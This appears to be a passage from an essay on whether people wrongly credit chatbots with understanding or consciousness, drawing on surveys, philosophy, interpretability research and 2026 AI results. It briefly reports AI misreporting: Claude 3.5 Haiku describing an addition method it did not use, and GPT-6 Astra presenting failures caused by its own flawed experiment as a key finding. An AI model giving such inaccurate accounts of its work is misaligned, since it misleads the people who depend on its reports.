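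Probably few respondents had a settled opinion before they were asked. Live Science notes that lay people do not understand phenomenal consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review article by Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that people may form judgements about consciousness on the spot, and that the framing of the question affects them. The large "not sure" group in AIMS is consistent with this. The safest reading is that between a tenth and a fifth of Americans will say a current AI system is sentient, and a much larger group will not rule it out.

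### Whether the belief is spreading

AIMS gives little sign that belief in machine consciousness spread along with chatbots up to the end of 2024, as would be expected if conversation with chatbots persuaded people that machines are conscious. The share who thought some AI was already sentient was about the same in 2023 as in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it was 17% in late 2024. On Colombatto and Fleming's scale, the share of people who answered above the lowest point fell from 67% to 57% in a year, although Colombatto and colleagues suspect that this reflects different samples rather than a real decline. Both series stop in 2024, and chatbots have become much more capable since.

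The evidence about individual users is also less clear than it first seemed. In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often gave it higher consciousness ratings. In 2024 the researchers asked separately about use of digital assistants such as Siri, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and "social AI" such as Replika, which offers companionship. Only social AI use was associated with higher consciousness ratings for ChatGPT. Here too the influence could run either way, since companion apps may persuade people that AI is conscious or may attract people who already think so.

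What a chatbot writes also affects how conscious it seems. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, describe an earlier survey in which 123 South Korean adults read 99 passages from AI replies and rated how conscious each seemed from 1 to 5. The researchers had coded the passages for eight features: reflection on its own thinking, logical reasoning, empathy, emotion, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and the expression of a subjective viewpoint. Self-reflection and emotional expression affected the ratings more than apparent knowledge did, so a chatbot that questions its own judgment may seem more conscious than one that explains tax law flawlessly.

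But the same feature could raise one person's ratings and lower another's, and for 41 of the 123 participants the eight features did not significantly predict the ratings. A sample this small, from one country, cannot establish a general rule. The results do suggest that the features that make a chatbot seem conscious differ from those that make it seem knowledgeable, and developers can change the first without making the system more capable.

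### Metaphors for AI

Asking people directly whether a machine has a mind may miss attitudes that they find hard to put into words. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors instead. From May 2023 to August 2024, with a few months missing, they asked about 1,000 Americans a month, recruited through Prolific, to complete a sentence of the form "AI is like ... because ...". They discarded answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT and sorted most of the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups. The most common groups compared AI to a brain (10%), a calculator or similar tool (10%), or a search engine (9%).

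To measure how human-like each metaphor was, they used AnthroScore, a method that Myra Cheng, Kristina Gligoric, Tiziano Piccardi and Dan Jurafsky had introduced in *AnthroScore* (2024). The idea is to hide the word for the machine and see whether a person or a thing would fit better in the gap. The researchers do this with RoBERTa, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The score is

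*A* = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

where P(he) is the probability that the model gives to "he" in the gap, and likewise for the other two words.

For example, the metaphor "AI is a teacher" becomes "___ is a teacher". If the model gave "he" a probability of 0.50, "she" 0.30 and "it" 0.02 (invented numbers), the human pronouns would be 0.80 / 0.02 = 40 times as likely as "it", and the score would be the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7. For "AI is a calculator", the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40, which gives a ratio of 0.05 and a score of about −3.0. A positive score means that the sentence reads more naturally about a person. Cheng and colleagues counted every metaphor with a positive score as anthropomorphic, whether the score was 0.1 or 3.7.

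By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons with a teacher, a friend or an assistant became more common, while comparisons with a computer or a search engine became rarer. The researchers also scored how close each metaphor's meaning was to words associated with warmth and with competence. Warmth scores rose by 41%, but competence scores fell by 8%.

The individual metaphors that treated AI as human scored very slightly lower for competence on average than the others, although the critics' argument implies that human-likeness and competence should rise together. This difference may be weak evidence of what people think AI can do. "Computer" and "search engine" were among the metaphor groups with the highest competence scores, so the average could fall just because fewer people chose them, even if nobody had come to think less of AI's abilities.

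AnthroScore measures how a sentence is worded, which is only indirect evidence of what its writer believes. "AI is like a library" and "AI is like a librarian" express nearly the same thought, but the second makes AI sound much more like a person. Someone who calls ChatGPT an assistant may just be repeating the term companies use for such products. This could be why human-like metaphors became more common while belief in sentient AI did not.

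The method is better suited to tracking how public language changes. When its inventors applied it to fifteen years of research papers, they found that anthropomorphic language had increased steadily and was most common in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on, which fits the complaint by LaCroix and his co-authors that technical writers borrow human terms that outsiders take literally. The increase in papers began long before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot be its only cause.

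The metaphor closest to the critics' all-powerful machine is "god", and it became more common. One participant wrote that AI is like a god because "It knows everything". But only 141 metaphors fell into this group, about 1% of the total and roughly twelve a month, so the trend is based on a small number of people. The researchers describe the group as treating AI as all-knowing and always present, which is different from thinking it can do anything. People who compared AI to a god also reported more trust in it and more willingness to use it. This looks more like the enthusiasm companies try to encourage than like fear of extinction.

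### Chatbots and expectations of AI in general

Chatbots can shape expectations of AI as a whole only if people regard them as typical of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) provides some evidence that many do. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, while 7% mentioned images and videos and 6% generative AI or large language models.

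Pew had not asked this before, so the answers do not show whether chatbots have displaced film robots. A large majority also thought of something other than a chatbot, and about half of the adults surveyed did not use chatbots. Conversations with chatbots can affect nonusers' expectations only indirectly, for example through news reports or friends. Still, critics studying where the public's picture of AI comes from should now look at ChatGPT before Hollywood films.

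In 2023, many Americans thought that very advanced AI was close. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports median forecasts of two years for AGI and five years for superintelligence, from an AIMS supplement conducted from May to July that year. The researchers deliberately left both terms undefined to find out how people responded to the words. The five-year forecast runs until 2028, but the two-year forecast ran out in mid-2025, when AI systems still fell short of the standard of a well-educated adult that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed.

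These medians leave out everyone who answered "never", so they overstate the public's confidence. Suppose 20% of respondents had said "never". If all the answers were ordered from soonest to latest, with "never" last, the median of the other 80% would be the forecast 40% of the way through. The median of all the answers, halfway through, would be the same date or a later one.

Different questions can also produce very different dates. AIMS respondents in 2023 expected sentient AI within about five years. A year later, Dreksler and colleagues asked when AI with subjective experience would be 50% likely to exist, and the public's median answer was 2050. Neither question allowed the answer "never", so that doesn't explain the difference. Such forecasts are reasonable evidence that people found dramatic progress plausible, but poor evidence that they firmly believed in a particular date. They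 also don't show that chatbots caused the expectation, since respondents had also heard company leaders and journalists discuss AGI.

### Intelligence without feeling

Psychologists who study mind perception, or how people judge another being's mental capacities, usually separate two dimensions. One covers planning, reasoning and acting, and the other covers feeling and being conscious. People attribute much more of the first than the second to ChatGPT. In a 2024 survey, Colombatto and colleagues asked people to rate how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The ten related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12.

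The same participants also took a quiz, which allowed the researchers to see which of these attributions went with following a chatbot's advice. It worked as follows:

1. Participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, for example Colombia or Germany.
2. They saw an answer that they believed came from ChatGPT. It actually came from someone who had taken the quiz earlier, and these answers were right about 62% of the time.
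3. They could keep their own answer or change it.

Each participant did this 40 times. When the advice contradicted them, they changed their answer in 58% of cases. Those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher changed their answers more often. Those who credited it with more feeling changed theirs slightly less often. The researchers found strong evidence against the idea that people who think ChatGPT is conscious are more inclined to take its advice.

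Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported more general trust in it, but they did not follow its advice more in the quiz. A survey that measured only reported trust would have suggested that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people defer to it. The researchers did not change anyone's beliefs, so they cannot conclude that attributing intelligence to a chatbot causes people to take its advice. They also note that attributing feelings to it might matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health.

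If the result holds more widely, convincing people that ChatGPT has no feelings would do little to stop them from trusting it too much on factual questions, because most of them don't think it has many feelings. They would need better information about when its answers are reliable.

People may judge a language model's goals separately from its other capacities. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, Pauketat and colleagues asked about 14 capacities of large language models and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to vary together. The answers fell into three groups. The first combined thinking analytically and being rational with being friendly and upholding human values. The second contained seeking power, having motivations of one's own and deciding one's own goals, and the third contained emotions and feelings. So respondents who thought a language model could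 reason well did not necessarily think it had ambitions. Mueller accuses believers in AI catastrophe of adding such ambitions.

The supplement also reports that people who attributed more mind to language models tended to see less existential risk from AI, which seems to count against the critics' claim. However, the researchers' overall measure of mind combined the desire for power with friendliness and respect for human values, and people who consider a chatbot friendly are likely to find it less frightening. The correlation therefore cannot show what happens when people attribute goals in particular. Experiments that vary an AI's autonomy and sentience separately are a better test. Dreksler and colleagues also found that 59% of the public thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, while 14% disagreed.

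People also link intelligence with consciousness to some extent. In the same survey, most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The AI researchers were more willing to separate the two, and there was no task on the list that most of them thought required subjective experience. Members of the public who think such work requires it might conclude that an AI that does the work well must be conscious. They could equally decide that it is only imitating a therapist or a judge.

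*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* suggests that the second reaction would be more common. In five experiments with a total of 3,455 participants, people imagined meeting future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, they rated these systems about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. Ratings rose if experts vouched for the system's consciousness or if participants formed an emotional bond with it, and rose most if a human had gradually turned into the AI while keeping their memories. Ratings also varied widely, and many were very high. But the low average counts against Chiarella and colleagues' view that people tend to credit chatbots with too much consciousness and animals with too little, at least when the animal is a chimpanzee.

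The critics' first premise, that people attribute human-like understanding to chatbots, is therefore easier to defend for intelligence than for consciousness. The 20 mental states that Colombatto and her colleagues listed included "knowing" and "reasoning" but not "understanding", so the evidence does not match the premise exactly. An average of 59 out of 100 is also far from unlimited faith. A critic can call it a plain mistake to think that ChatGPT feels guilt, but the belief that it can reason may be at least partly correct, so the second premise depends on what these systems can do.

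## Whether chatbots understand

The critics' second premise is that people are wrong to attribute human-like understanding to chatbots. That could be true of one thing people attribute and false of another. Suppose a student asks a chatbot why there are infinitely many prime numbers and gets a correct explanation. The student could draw four different conclusions:

- The chatbot is competent at this kind of task, so it will usually get such explanations right.
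- It understands the proof, meaning that it grasps what the terms mean and how the steps depend on one another, and could use that grasp on a changed problem.
- It thinks as a person does, and reached the explanation through similar steps.
- It is conscious, so being the chatbot feels like something.

Competence, understanding, human-like understanding and feelings are different things, and evidence that a chatbot has one is not evidence that it has the next. A single good explanation of a proof about prime numbers hardly shows even competence, because the proof is in countless textbooks. Correctly answering many new questions would show competence, but a pocket calculator can do that too, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. A system might also understand primes in a way that no human mind does, and understanding primes does not obviously require feelings.

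### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument that chatbots don't understand language dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place.

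For a while this works. When the islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that it sounds like a great idea, because similar messages drew similar replies before. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and cannot help. The reasoning behind the story runs as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate with it.
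2. A language model learns only from form, which is to say from the words themselves and the patterns they make.
3. Form alone does not reveal how words relate to what speakers intend.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however well it predicts words.

Bender and Koller put a version of the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and its replies were useless. Current chatbots answer such questions sensibly. That doesn't refute the thought experiment, because the octopus had overheard only two people, while a chatbot's training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons. But it suggests that the octopus fails partly because it lacks relevant text, and not only because it lacks contact with the world. Anyone defending the argument today has to say that a chatbot's words lack meaning even when its answers are good. The argument then no longer predicts any particular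 failure, so it is hard to test.

The second step also holds less well now, because developers train leading models on images as well as text and reward them for writing programs that pass tests. Bender and Koller anticipated something like this when they discussed a model that learns only from the text of computer programs. They granted that a learner able to interpret tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, would have partial access to what the programs mean. By their own account, then, much current training goes beyond form. It does so mostly for code and for things that cameras can record, and program tests carry no information about what a word like "grief" means.

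Whether the first step is right depends on one's theory of meaning. Freire and colleagues point out that the parrot argument, discussed below, works only if meaning is a relation to something outside the speaker's head, and that other theories exist. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its content from its role in inference. To classify something as a dog, for example, is to be able to infer that it is an animal. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have applied this theory to language models. Freire and colleagues doubt that it fits, because a model's internal processing does not look much like the inferences the theory describes, and the theory relies on non-linguistic representations that a model doesn't start with.

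Whether a chatbot understands may also depend on the word. Nobody learns what "prime" means by having someone point at a prime number, and a system that could define primes, recognise them and reason about them in new cases would understand most of what the word means. It is much harder to believe that a system could understand "nausea" this well without ever having felt it.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which strings together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. The phrase became famous, but most of their paper was about other matters, such as the energy costs of large models and the biases in their training text. Freire and colleagues read the phrase as a claim about how models learn language, without the shared situations and purposes in which people learn it. On that reading,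 a model could be a stochastic parrot and still be extremely capable, but they think that people often misread the phrase as denying that such models have any capacities or learned internal structure.

Others infer a lack of understanding directly from the mechanism. Shardlow and Przybyła (2024), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, consider a model that correctly answers "Manchester" when asked which city has the oldest train station in the world. In their view, the model does not know what a train station is and has simply trained on text in which "oldest", "train station" and "Manchester" often occur together. That would be a fair description of a program that only counted words, but for a neural network with billions of adjustable connections it is a hypothesis about what the network has learned, which researchers can test by examining its internal workings.

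### Ji's argument from creativity

Ji relies on a different idea, which the linguist Noam Chomsky called the creative aspect of language use. According to this idea, human speech is creative because circumstances do not determine it, it has no upper limit, and it is still appropriate to the situation. Vincent Carchidi had already used the idea to argue that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is not comparable to human intelligence. Ji argues that ChatGPT's use of language has none of these three properties. Each part of the argument depends on a factual premise about the chatbots of 2023, and these premises can now be checked against later systems.

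Ji cites ChatGPT's need for a prompt as evidence that it is not free from its circumstances. Language models still compute nothing until they receive text, but a prompt can leave nearly everything unspecified. In August 2026, Anthropic described a research version of its model Claude that was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The model could not do so, but it produced a new result on a related question as an unintended by-product.

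A stricter follower of Chomsky could reply that the preceding text fixes the model's probabilities and a random draw then picks each word, so every word is either determined or random, while creative speech is supposed to be neither. But anyone who thinks speech comes from physical processes in the brain may have to say the same of people. Ji also contrasts the model's "probabilistic calculation" with a speaker's internal knowledge of language, but the two sides disagree about whether such a calculation can amount to knowledge.

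Ji's premise about how much text a chatbot can follow is out of date. Ji says generative AI has a long-term memory problem that makes it "impossible" to follow the context of a conversation or tell a coherent story at length. The first ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, but since 2024 Google has offered models that take in a million tokens, the length of several long novels. Models in 2025 were still very bad at storing new long-term memories, so a model could follow a long conversation and retain nothing of it the next day.

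Memory was arguably the wrong test. Chomsky argues that there is no limit in principle to the sentences a person can produce, even though everyone's memory is finite and people eventually lose track of what they are saying. Much weaker models than today's could already generate new sentences endlessly.

On appropriateness, Ji observes that a chatbot may produce biased or offensive text because of its training data. Chatbots still do this, but so do people, so an occasional lapse cannot show that a speaker lacks the ability to speak appropriately. Freire and colleagues doubt that chatbots understand in the human sense, but they describe language models as able to generate long, new and contextually appropriate text on a wide range of subjects, and so come close to granting two of the three criteria.

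Ji also holds, following another writer, that a chatbot and a person are functionally alike only if they produce similar outputs "via the same causal structure". By that standard, a system that worked differently from a brain could never understand anything, whatever it did. Looking at a real mechanism makes it easier to judge whether this standard is reasonable.

### Looking inside the models

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on nothing but lists of legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Nobody gave the model the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then did two things:

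1. They trained a simple program to read the state of each square from the activity inside the model. It could do so, which suggests that the model had built an internal record of the board.
2. They changed that internal activity to match a slightly different board. The model's predictions changed too, towards moves that were legal on the altered board.

Freire and colleagues warn that a network can contain information without using it. The intervention matters most because it shows that this model was using its record of the board. A system that sees only symbols can therefore learn something about the situation they describe, which counts against the claim that form reveals nothing beyond itself. However, a list of Othello moves completely determines the board position, while English sentences describe the world much more loosely.

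Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found evidence of something similar in ordinary language models. They could estimate where places are and when events happened from activity inside Meta's Llama 2 models. Freire and colleagues accept that models develop internal representations of parts of the world but deny that this settles whether the models understand. Two networks can have similar internal patterns while responding to different features of their input. The models also acquired these representations by predicting text, without acting in the world or trying to find out what is true.

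Anthropic's researchers published an especially clear example in 2025. They traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. To do this they built a substitute for part of the network out of components that are easier to interpret, followed which components influenced which, and checked the result by suppressing some of them. The model had two paths working in parallel:

1. One path estimated the size of the answer and arrived at something around 92.
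2. The other path looked only at the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Nothing in the traced computation matched this description. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but developed its own way of doing addition during training.

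This example tells against both extremes in the debate. The model had not simply memorised "36 + 59 = 95" as a string of symbols. The component that handles 6 and 9 was also active in quite different contexts, for instance when the model was predicting the year in a citation from a journal's volume number. That is a real, reusable piece of arithmetic, even if it resembles a small lookup table. But someone who read the model's explanation and pictured it carrying the 1 would have been wrong about how it works. (The method has limits. By the researchers' own account, it gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.)

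The false explanation is a reason to distrust what chatbots write about themselves. People also misreport their own mental processes, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. But Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, explains a particular weakness of chatbots' reports. Human writing is full of references to thoughts and feelings, so a model that learns from it would describe them whether or not it had any. Shevlin also recalls an experiment in which a version of Claude, running a vending business in Anthropic's offices, announced that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

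### Denying an ability because it works differently

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have pointed out that people can also err in the opposite direction from anthropomorphism, through what they call anthropocentric bias. They describe two forms. In one, researchers treat a failed test as proof that a model lacks an ability, when the failure had an incidental cause, such as an awkwardly worded question or too little room to work out the answer. In the other, they accept that a model performs well but deny that it has the ability because it does not do the task the way humans do.

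Ji's requirement of the same causal structure is a clear case of the second. It would imply that Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot add, although the model reliably gets such sums right by a procedure that makes mathematical sense. A person who added in the same way, estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, would be doing mental arithmetic.

Mechanisms still matter because they help predict where a system will fail. Estimating the size and checking the last digit is enough for two-digit numbers, but with twenty-digit numbers the estimate would leave many candidates with the right last digit. The schoolbook method works at any length. A critic therefore has a good objection if a model's method breaks down on harder versions of the same task, but not if the method is merely strange.

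The better objection comes from studies cited by Freire and colleagues, which report that language models' reasoning is less robust than people's, transfers less well to unfamiliar problems, and relies heavily on familiar associations. These findings need rechecking with every generation of models, but they are the right kind of evidence. Freire and colleagues also report an argument by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and others that scaling up machine learning cannot feasibly recreate open-ended human cognition, because the computation would be intractable. If that is correct, chatbots will not come to think as people do, but they might still outperform people by thinking in some other way.

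### Agents, actors or machines

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the boldest case that chatbots understand, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, because they think it is a mistake to start from token prediction or a theory of the mind. They argue that anyone who answers questions successfully knows things, that anyone who knows things believes them, and so on, until they conclude that the chatbot has understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. When critics object that chatbots make silly mistakes and have no body, they reply that people make silly mistakes too and ask whether a body is necessary.

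Their replies to the standard objections are often good, and they are right that mistakes alone prove little. Their chain of inferences is less secure. A critic can accept that ChatGPT "answers" questions in the sense that a website does, but deny that this kind of answering requires knowledge. More importantly, the inferences are plausible because answering, knowing and wanting go together in people, but it still needs to be shown that they also go together in a machine.

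Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a more cautious view in 2023: a chatbot is playing a role. They illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot of the time could say that it had thought of something and answer every question consistently without having settled on any object. If the user gave up and asked for the answer, and then had the software generate that last reply again, it might name a different object that fitted all the earlier answers equally well. The chatbot was producing what someone who had thought of an object would say. (A system that writes out hidden intermediate steps could record an object there first, so the example may not hold for every current chatbot.)

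The appeal of this view is that users can keep taking the intentional stance towards a chatbot, as they would towards a character in a play, without believing it has a mind. Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, treats a strict version of the view as one of three frameworks for interpreting chatbots.

On the first framework, which Shevlin calls "mindless machines", all talk of mental states is false and unhelpful. Its defenders usually argue that a chatbot is "just" predicting tokens or multiplying matrices, which leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. Shevlin replies by drawing on the vision scientist David Marr, who held that an information-processing system can be understood on several levels at once. A person's sense of temperature, for instance, serves to detect when it is too hot or cold, does so by comparing signals from warm and cold sensors, and relies on nerve cells to carry those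 signals. None of these descriptions makes the others redundant, and a complete account of the nerve cells would not prove that nobody ever feels cold. If a lower-level description were enough to rule out a mind, it would rule out human minds as well.

Shevlin does think the defence contains an insight. Some mental concepts, which he calls "deep", depend on a particular mechanism. A small share of people report little or no mental imagery, yet many of them can do tasks that others do by picturing objects. Psychologists conclude that these people manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, so "mental imagery" is a fairly deep concept. Belief is "shallow" by comparison, because people attribute it based mainly on stable behaviour. Shevlin borrows a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to illustrate the contrast. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but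 not that submarines swim, because they reserve "swim" for certain ways of moving and use "fly" more loosely.

"Understand" seems to belong partly to both groups. When a user asks whether ChatGPT understands a tax form, the answer depends on whether it can apply the rules correctly to an unusual case. When a user of a companion app asks whether it understands how lonely they are, they may well mean something only a being with feelings could do. A chatbot could understand in the first sense but not the second.

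The second framework, "mere roleplay", allows mental language as a useful fiction. Shevlin objects that companies design companion apps to wear down the detachment users need to keep treating them as fiction. Shevlin also argues that in ordinary role-play, a character sounds distressed because a real actor intends to portray distress. If nothing in a chatbot has real intentions, it is puzzling that predictions based on intentions work so well.

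One could answer that the training text supplies the patterns and no author is needed. Shevlin compares this to the Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result still makes some sense. He thinks the comparison suits early language models, which drifted between voices, better than present assistants, which keep a steady character, take in new information and use it to act.

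Shevlin therefore turns to the third framework, in which chatbots are "minimal cognitive agents" with something like beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He defends this as a serious possibility but doesn't claim to have proved it. A chatbot could easily count as having beliefs on Dennett's view, but Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are internal structures of a specific kind, so a system could behave as if it had beliefs while having none. Shevlin suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other information. A chess computer would score low because its "beliefs" concern only chess. A chatbot would score higher but still differ from a person, who can keep a new belief for life.

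Shevlin's approach seems the most useful of the three, because it turns a yes-or-no question into several that researchers can investigate. It also differs greatly from what Cappelen and Dever claim. Shevlin sets aside whether a chatbot's internal states are truly about anything, so a supporter of the octopus argument can accept most of his points and still deny that chatbots grasp meaning.

He also sets aside consciousness, for which the evidence is far weaker. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited by Freire and colleagues, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. The survey predates ChatGPT. David Chalmers has since named several obstacles to consciousness in language models, including the lack of a unified agent and of certain kinds of feedback within the network, but he takes the possibility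 of conscious successors seriously. Shardlow and Przybyła go further and argue that a model with the usual architecture cannot be conscious. They rely on integrated information theory, one of several competing theories of consciousness, so their conclusion is only as strong as that theory. No existing test, including fluent conversation, can settle whether a chatbot is conscious.

### The record at the end of 2026

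On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it is probably the most famous problem in mathematics. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. Three months earlier, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had said the problem was no closer to a solution.

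Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he checked the proof himself at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also found no errors.

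Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work over several months, and argues that current AI could not have managed it without him. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge recalls starting the search in a simpler area of mathematics, then moving it to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end.

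Other results needed much less guidance. In October OpenAI released a collection of solutions to open problems. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the news under an ironic headline, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and had to add a note for readers who took it literally and scolded him for belittling the models. The joke is a fair reply to anyone who uses "parrot" to mean a system that can only repeat what it has read, since no such proof existed for it to repeat. It does not address the narrower claim that the models lack communicative intentions. That claim may matter least in mathematics,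 because a formal proof's form determines whether it is correct.

The proof also shows that verifying an argument doesn't require understanding it. The checking software verified every step, and nobody supposes that it understands number theory. People do not yet understand the whole proof either. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. The second version of Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. But finding an argument is different from checking it. Lean's rules determine which steps are allowed but not which are worth trying, and a system that helps to choose well among them has at least a good part of what people mean by understanding mathematics.

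Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and judges the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November 2026 met that standard on any task. The six included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts, and they chose their own output over better work by people.

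An earlier round in October covered 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, despite being given many examples. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

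The headline result sounds slightly worse for the models than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and removing tasks that models can do tends to lower their scores. A score below 100% means only that an employer would send the work back, which also happens to capable people. The failures do not prove a lack of understanding, but mistaking a fault in one's own experiment for a discovery suggests a poor grasp of the experiment's purpose, at least on that occasion.

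In people, abilities usually occur together. Someone who could supply a crucial idea for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably notice that a fifth of an experiment had come back blank. The mathematical result and the botched experiment came from different companies' models, but neither company's best model met Epoch's standard. A user who thinks a chatbot understands prime numbers may therefore be largely right, but still be wrong to expect the other abilities that a person with that understanding would have. Forecasters risk the same mistake when they treat a major success in mathematics as a sign that AI will soon match people at everything else.

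## How talk of thinking machines became talk of superintelligence

People drew sweeping conclusions from a machine's single success long before any machine could hold a conversation. On February 14, 1946, the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia showed reporters ENIAC, an electronic calculator it had built in secret for the US Army. ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second, then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, less time than the shell would have spent in the air. The next day, a Philadelphia newspaper reported that the "30-Ton Electronic Brain" "Thinks Faster than Einstein".

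The critics' third premise is that seeing human-like understanding in chatbots makes an all-powerful AI seem near. If that is how the expectation arises, it should have been weak when machines seemed nothing like people and grown as they came to seem more human. The record since 1946 only partly fits this pattern.

### Electronic brains

*ENIAC* (Martin, 1995) analysed the headlines of 48 articles about the machine from 1946 and 1947. The headlines called it a brain, a robot, a wizard and a "mechanical Einstein", and the New York Post wrote that it "Won't Mind the Baby - Yet". ENIAC's builders were more modest. John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told a school pupil that a calculating machine can do arithmetic but not algebra, so a person must first work out which sums it should do. In Britain, the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to The Times to complain about its headline "An Electronic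 Brain". The paper printed his letter, but the same month a government department announced a new British computer as an "Automatic Brain".

Martin thinks the headlines shaped public opinion for decades. She cites surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines". They agreed, for example, that computers can think as a human being does and that "there is no limit to what these machines can do". The second statement is close to the omnipotence assumption, and people agreed with it decades before ChatGPT.

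The two beliefs appear together, as the critics would expect, but the surveys cannot show that the ENIAC headlines were responsible. They had no comparison group of people who had missed the headlines, and the first survey came 17 years later, when people had also seen computers in films and, in some cases, at work. Martin also does not report how strongly the answers were correlated.

In Martin's account, journalists spread the myth and computer scientists tried to correct it. Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, think this lets the scientists off too lightly. They went through about 1,800 articles in Scientific American and New Scientist from the 1950s to 1975, some of them written by leading AI researchers, and read about 200 closely. They found three habits that kept the idea of a thinking machine going:

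- **Borrowed words.** In 1971 New Scientist ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling". The robot had a sense of touch.
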